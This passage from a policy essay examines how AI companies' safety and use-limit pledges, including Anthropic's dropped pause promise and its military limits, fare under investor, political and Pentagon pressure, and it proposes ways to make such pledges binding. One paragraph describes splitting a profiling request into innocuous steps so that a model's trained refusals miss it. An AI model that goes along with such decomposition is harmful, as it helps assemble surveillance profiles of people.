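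Outside shareholders will have very little voting power in Anthropic. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, the trust will generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Another class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, carries no vote. Before the offering, preferred shareholders chose one of the seven directors, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

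This protects Anthropic's policies from a shareholder revolt, but it equally protects managers' freedom to change them. The trust had a say in the scaling policy, and Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause. The trust agreement isn't public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, so the people meant to benefit from that purpose have no claim of their own.

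Anthropic also warned investors in its IPO filing that its safety stance could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It said the Pentagon dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

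Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to defend themselves against later lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what will happen. But they help a company that wants to keep a costly promise, because a shareholder who has read that safety may reduce profits will find it harder to claim later that the company hid this.

The scaling policy still contains thresholds. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) found new wording in the November amendment, where Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach the policy's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It told investors this while trying to sell them shares, so at least the disclosure part of the policy was working under commercial pressure.

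A real pause would be a harder test. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. During a pause, Anthropic could use much of this capacity to serve customers with existing models, but it would still owe the money while rivals released better ones. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, which gave it a large cushion. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to ask whether the authority to stop a release would survive a missed revenue target.

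### The six-week delay

Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it briefly did. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

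Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect might be small because other research continues and competitors keep training. Six weeks of better security could still be worth having, since a stolen model is dangerous regardless of when it was trained.

Anthropic's public offering evidently did not prevent a short delay. No promise required the delay, since the company had withdrawn the one that might have required it nine months earlier. A company that drops a pledge may therefore still do what the pledge called for. But without a pledge, outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a second delay, or object if it ends the first one early. A six-week delay that managers chose themselves is also weak evidence of what they would do if safety required a year.

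### The banks' climate alliance

Anthropic argued that it couldn't pause without its rivals, which might suggest that a joint promise would have lasted. Competing banks made a joint promise through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Forty-three banks founded the alliance in April 2021 with United Nations support, and membership later passed 140. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets.

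Republican officials in the United States argued that such alliances were illegal boycotts of fossil fuel companies. In October 2022, attorneys general from 19 states demanded documents from six large American banks. Some states were also customers of financial firms. West Virginia barred several large firms from state banking contracts in 2022, and Texas restricted government business, including public bond work, with firms it judged to be boycotting energy companies. A bank that wanted to underwrite a Texas school district's bonds therefore had a direct reason to leave its alliance.

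The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, just after Trump's election victory. Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the requirement to align with a 1.5°C limit on warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. Barclays said the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The alliance suspended its activities in August and closed in October.

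Politics explains the timing of the banks' departures better than a revolt by private shareholders does. Investor and political pressure came partly from the same officials, because Republican-led states controlled pension and other public funds, and some withdrew money from asset managers over climate policy. Other investors criticised the banks for leaving.

The case shows the risk of relying on rivals to join a pledge. Joint membership should have ensured that no bank was put at a disadvantage by keeping the promise. But it also gave hostile officials a list of targets and a legal theory about collusion, and each departure made the remaining members easier to single out. The drug makers that refused to supply drugs for executions had no formal alliance to leave and hardly any revenue at stake.

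Many banks kept their individual 2050 goals for a time despite the alliance's collapse, but in February 2025 Wells Fargo dropped its goal for the emissions it finances. Leaving the alliance may have let some banks quiet their critics without changing much of what they did, but it also removed a common standard for checking banks' promises.

### The coalition that asked for AI principles

Investors have also pressed companies to make new promises. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies, launched a coalition in September 2022 to persuade 44 technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. The coalition began with 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion. Within about a year and a half, 19 of the 44 companies had published their first principles, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

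Some companies privately told the coalition that its pressure had started or sped up their work. Others would probably have published principles anyway, since OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch and public interest in AI then rose everywhere. The World Benchmarking Alliance attributes at least some of the progress directly to the coalition, though its wider evidence is only a correlation. Among the 200 companies it assesses, the number with principles rose from 52 in September 2023 to 71 a year later, but the share of those companies that mentioned human rights in their principles fell slightly.

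The coalition had less success with the most powerful companies. By November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies it had approached had responded in some way, and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft was actively engaging. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta had poor records, even though the coalition had grown to 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion. That figure overstates the investors' leverage, since it counts everything they manage, and few would sell a large technology holding because a company did not answer a letter.

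The coalition calls principles a "safe" disclosure and now asks for evidence that companies apply them. Publishing principles is easy and forbids almost nothing, so companies could satisfy these investors without giving up any sales. Alphabet had published its principles years earlier, and it deleted their ban on weapons despite investors' interest in AI ethics.

### What investors attacked, ignored and defended

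OpenAI's investors demanded that it drop the promise that directly limited their returns. They tied funding to this demand, set deadlines and got what they wanted. They were more flexible about who appointed the directors, at least once a state official might have gone to court over it.

Investors mostly ignored promises whose failure didn't seem to affect the value of their shares. Missed emissions targets brought no measurable market reaction, and companies have their own reasons to let targets slip, even when no investor demands it. Tonello's *Emission Impossible* describes a poll of sustainability executives in which 55% named cost, returns or competition for capital as likely to make their company change or delay a climate target. Anthropic's military limits seem to have drawn little public attention from investors until the Pentagon's retaliation threatened the rest of its business.

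Investors defended promises that cost little, such as publishing AI principles, or that kept the investors themselves out of legal or moral trouble. Cluster weapons are the best example of the second kind. Investors in countries that had banned these weapons had reasons to avoid Elbit however much it earned, and campaigners made a similar case against Textron. By contrast, a pause in AI training is expensive, and investors who worry about catastrophe can't avoid it by owning shares in a different company.

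## Ways to make an AI commitment harder to abandon

A California law requires large AI developers to follow their own safety policies, but a developer can still change its policy if it publishes and explains the change. In February 2026, nearly eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law would not have prevented this. Other ways to make a commitment harder to abandon have similar gaps, and they differ mostly in who can undo the commitment and how hard it is to do so.

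### Laws that hold a company to its own policy

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore remove a safeguard up to 30 days before explaining why, and the explanation doesn't need anyone's approval.

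SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. In the earlier model of a single demand, a specific pledge needed a legal penalty of about $297 million to survive the largest threat, so the fine alone would rarely change a decision. A lawsuit could matter more, because it would publicise the breach and make it hard to deny.

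The whistleblower rules may do more than the fine to hold developers to their commitments. They bar developers from punishing safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, and require large developers to give those staff an anonymous way to report internally. But they protect only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who builds a secret exemption for a customer might not qualify.

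New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same duties from 1 January 2027. The original version, signed in December 2025, also required an annual independent audit and banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and the act's whistleblower protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. To prepare for enforcement, New York opened registration for developers on 10 November, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Congress could override both states' laws, and Cooley notes that the White House has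 urged it to do so.

SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* do little to protect limits on military use. Neither lists surveillance among its catastrophic risks, and both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the customer with the most power to demand an exemption can write one into the contract. The RAISE Act has no such exception for federal contracts, but that helps little because it already excludes lawful federal activity.

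SB 53 requires developers to publish any "generally applicable restrictions" on the use of each new frontier model when they release it. Outsiders could compare these disclosures to see when a general ban disappeared, though a private exemption for one customer wouldn't show up.

### False statements to consumers and investors

Older laws against deception cover promises on any subject. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A company that advertised a limit on surveillance and secretly waived it might break these laws if customers had chosen the product partly because of the limit.

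The penalties can be far larger than SB 53's. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over claims that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. But the FTC, as a federal agency, may not want to sue a company for secretly giving the Pentagon what it asked for. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

Investors can themselves sue a company that misleads them about facts that matter to the value of its shares, but suits over vague promises are hard to win. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a shareholder suit against Cigna, holding that the insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance were too vague for investors to rely on. Vague wording therefore gives a company legal room to retreat, so a company that wants others to believe its commitment has a reason to make it specific.

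Deception law mainly applies to companies that say one thing while doing another, so it does little when a company withdraws a commitment openly. Google withdrew its ban on AI weapons openly in 2025, which gave anyone dealing with it afterwards fair notice.

### Contract terms agreed early

A use restriction is easiest to agree on before either side depends on the other. At that point, the customer can still choose another product, and the seller can turn down the sale without risking its other plans. Once a customer has built its operations around the product, it may see an old restriction as a threat, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

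Insisting on early terms can cost sales, as Microsoft's loss of the Nimbus contract suggests. Both parties can also agree to drop a restriction later. Even if the seller refuses, US federal contracts normally let the government end the deal for its own convenience.

A company could make it harder to privately exempt a government from certain named limits by promising its other customers that no government will get such an exemption. If it then granted one, it would breach its contracts with thousands of hospitals, banks and software firms. This is close to Schelling's remedy, in which a person who makes a bet to commit to a course of action bets with too many people to buy off. Each customer's damages might be small, but many could use the breach as a reason to leave.

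This method is now of little use with the Pentagon, whose policy since January 2026 has been to put "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that Trump's June memorandum will lead to more contract requirements for companies that supply the military and intelligence agencies.

### Control after sale

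A seller that runs a model on its own servers has much more control than one that hands over a copy. The table compares a typical case of each.

| | On the seller's servers | Installed on a customer's classified network |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller can see | Requests and answers, unless it has agreed not to keep or read them | Usually nothing |
| Blocking one request | The seller's filters can do it | Only filters delivered with the model can do it, and the customer may control them |
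| Stopping all use | The seller closes the account | The seller can only refuse to supply the next version |
| Changing the model | At any time | Only if the customer installs an update |

Some arrangements fall in between. The deciding factor is who holds the controls, and a contract can shift them between developer and customer even if the model stays where it is. For example, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings on request.

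Refusals trained into a model still work on an isolated network, but they are crude because the model can't check who is asking or what happens to the answer. An analyst who wants a profile of a protester can split the request, asking first for a timeline of one phone's movements and then for a list of the phones that were near it.

A seller with control also needs to know where to look for misuse, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200. Closer monitoring would find more misuse, but the seller would have to read more of what innocent customers write, and many businesses would refuse to buy on those terms.

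The buyer can demand that the seller give up its controls, as Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to do, or it can make those controls matter less. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), blames Biden's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". If agencies keep several suppliers ready, each supplier has less leverage because its refusal would disrupt their work less.

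### Outside checks

An outside reviewer makes a breach more likely to be discovered and harder to explain away. The White House commitments did not provide for audits, and public evidence confirmed only about half of what companies had promised. Morar and Trivedi warned in 2023 that the commitments also lacked timelines, and proposed that companies and civil society groups agree in advance on the consequences of missing them.

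SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. California has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November 2026 the state recommended, but has not yet enacted, compulsory outside testing during training, development and deployment, with baseline standards set by the state and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

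A company can dismiss an auditor it has hired voluntarily, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Legal registration and independence rules help with both problems. An auditor of military use would also need security clearance and the customer's consent, because those rules don't give access to classified buildings.

An easier check is a regular public statement that no customer is exempt from the company's named limits. Some internet companies have used a similar statement, called a warrant canary, to signal that they have received no secret demand for users' data. If the statement stops appearing, readers can infer that a customer may have received an exemption. This works only if people watch for the statement, and a single missed one could just mean that somebody forgot to publish it.

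### Rivals who make the same promise

If all suppliers refuse, the customer has no substitute. But any one supplier can end that protection by accepting, and several have already done so with the Pentagon. The drug makers' refusal has lasted, but the banks' climate alliance collapsed.

An agreement among rivals also creates legal risk. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and jointly refusing to deal with a customer can violate it even if the motive is ethical. A court might be more willing to accept a shared safety standard that each company applies for itself than a pact not to sell the Pentagon a particular service. Private parties who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against even discussing such a pact.

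Companies can lower the antitrust risk by deciding separately and announcing their decisions publicly. Most drug makers seem to have done this, with a campaign group approaching them one at a time. Congress could also change the law. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill.

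### Rules for changing the pledge

Most companies can change a published policy overnight. A waiting period before a change takes effect gives employees and customers time to object while the company can still reconsider. Many Google employees had no chance to object before the company's 2026 Pentagon deal.

Requiring a company to explain why it is changing a commitment helps outsiders judge the change, but a company under pressure can nearly always find a respectable reason. A vote by an independent body is a stronger protection if that body can block the change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had only a right to be consulted on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas the attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring could have challenged it in court.

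An end date prevents arguments like the one over Moderna's patent promise, but a patient customer can wait for the commitment to expire. Setting the date several years away, with a decision on renewal due well before then, makes it less likely that the company will have to make that decision during a crisis.

All these rules must apply to themselves. Otherwise managers can abolish the waiting period on Monday and the pledge on Tuesday.

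### A vague promise rewritten

Suppose an AI company promises, "We will not support harmful surveillance." It could later argue that surveillance allowed by law isn't harmful, or that renting out a model isn't support. A stricter version might read:

> No government agency, or company working for one, may use our models to combine people's location, web browsing or communications records into profiles unless a court has authorised it. This includes records bought from commercial sellers. Our chief legal officer must approve every government contract under this rule and state publicly every six months whether any customer has an exemption. We have broken this commitment if we sign a contract that permits the prohibited use, or if a customer still has access 14 days after our outside reviewer finds such use. We may loosen any part of this commitment only after 90 days' public notice, with reasons,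 and a majority vote of our independent trustees. The commitment ends on 31 December 2031 unless we renew it.

The earlier model can give a rough idea of what the changes do. The audience cost is still $300 million, and refusing the customer costs $140 million. Like these figures, the values below for p (the chance of discovery) and s (the share of the audience that accepts there was a breach) are invented.

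| Version | p | s | Cost of a secret breach ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 27 |
| Add the defined use | 0.3 | 0.7 | 63 |
| Add the responsible officer and public statements | 0.5 | 0.7 | 105 |
| Add the reviewer and the test for breach | 0.8 | 0.9 | 216 |

The definition removes the need to argue about what is harmful, and it covers purchased data, the gap that worried Amodei. The officer must sign a statement that would be false if the company granted a secret exemption, so one senior person has a strong reason to object. The test sets out what the company must do when it discovers misuse, and how quickly. In this example, the pledge becomes worth keeping only once the reviewer is in place.

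The change procedure deals with open withdrawal rather than secret breach, so it isn't in the table. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Managers bound by a 90-day rule could truthfully have replied that they had no power to agree by Friday. Schelling thought this kind of weakness could strengthen a negotiator. Hegseth might still have punished the company, and a threat that made refusal cost more than $300 million would defeat this pledge too.

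The rewritten promise has drawbacks. The reviewer can't find misuse on a network that outsiders may not inspect, so the company would have to get the reviewer a security clearance, turn down such work or admit that the promise's test doesn't cover it. The rule would also stop police from using the model to trace a missing hiker from phone records without a court order. An exception for emergencies would fix that, but any agency could then dispute what counts as an emergency.

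### Why enforceable limits provoke the buyer

A filter or an off switch is more credible than a written promise because it can stop the customer. That ability also gives a military buyer a reason to remove the filter or switch and, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, grounds to exclude the seller.

Exclusion can threaten a seller's supplies as well as its sales. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) described Hegseth's threatened ban on commercial dealings as a "death sentence" for any company that relies on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips. Amazon and Nvidia also work with the Pentagon, so an AI developer could lose the storage and chips it needs to serve any customer.

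Sellers can reduce the conflict by making their controls predictable enough for the customer to plan around. The government's most persuasive concern is that a model could stop working in the middle of an operation. A seller could show before delivery which tasks the model refuses, promise notice before suspending access, and enforce some limits by declining to renew the contract.

The delay weakens the restriction more for some uses than for others. A government that builds profiles of millions of people is likely to need the model for months, so a seller that cuts off access after 14 days can still prevent much of the harm. But an autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people in seconds, so limits on weapons need to work before deployment, through testing and decisions about which systems to supply.

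### Bills and purchasing rules

Congress could take the dispute out of contract negotiations by limiting by law what the military may do with AI. An "any lawful use" clause would then allow fewer uses, whichever company signed it.

Several Democratic senators introduced bills in 2026 that would write limits on military AI into law. Elissa Slotkin's bill, announced in March, would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons (*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, 2026). Adam Schiff's, introduced in June, would give a named human commander final authority over any use of force by AI-enabled weapons and require records of how the weapons chose targets, according to MeriTalk. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require a senior official to approve a list of "high-consequence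 actions", according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*.

The annual defence bill is the most likely route for any of this, because Congress passes one every year. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. That version would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, a phrase already in Pentagon policy, and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to intervene and take manual control, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. However, it largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

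Those provisions would strengthen contracts whose limits depend on existing law or policy, such as OpenAI's, because the administration can rewrite a policy but not a statute. The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the Democrats' separate bills, so a company's own promise on surveillance would still matter.

Liang adds that the House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits. Just Security had judged it increasingly likely that the final act would contain substantial provisions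 on military AI.

Purchasing rules could settle some of the same questions. LawAI notes that the previous year's defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones. Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. The group also proposes a "five-second rule", arguing that a person with less than five seconds to review an AI's decision will just approve it.

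The administration has used purchasing rules to push against such commitments. Hegseth's January order covers only his own department, but in March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, drafted a clause that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. If agencies adopt such a clause, a company could face the Pentagon's demand even when it sells a chatbot to a housing office. Agencies can also add contract terms much faster than Congress can pass a statute.

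### The risk of locking in a mistake

Making a pledge harder to abandon also makes it harder to correct. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma for lawmakers: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies face the same problem with their own promises. Anthropic, for example, said its own tests were often inconclusive. A company that had to keep using such a test would waste money and might falsely reassure people.

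The best approach is to fix the procedure for changing a pledge more firmly than the pledge's technical details. A company could update its tests freely and tighten its limits immediately, but loosening those limits would require notice and an independent vote. In a real emergency, the trustees could grant a public exception that expires after 30 days. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have replaced a bad test, but it would have had to persuade somebody else before giving up its promise to pause.

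Delay would still do harm in some cases. If a ban on a military use blocked a defence against incoming missiles, 90 days would be far too long, and even an emergency vote might be too slow. Companies can reduce that risk by reserving their strictest procedures for a few narrow prohibitions whose effects they understand well. A ban on compiling profiles from purchased location data suits those procedures better than a numerical threshold for a kind of model nobody has built yet.
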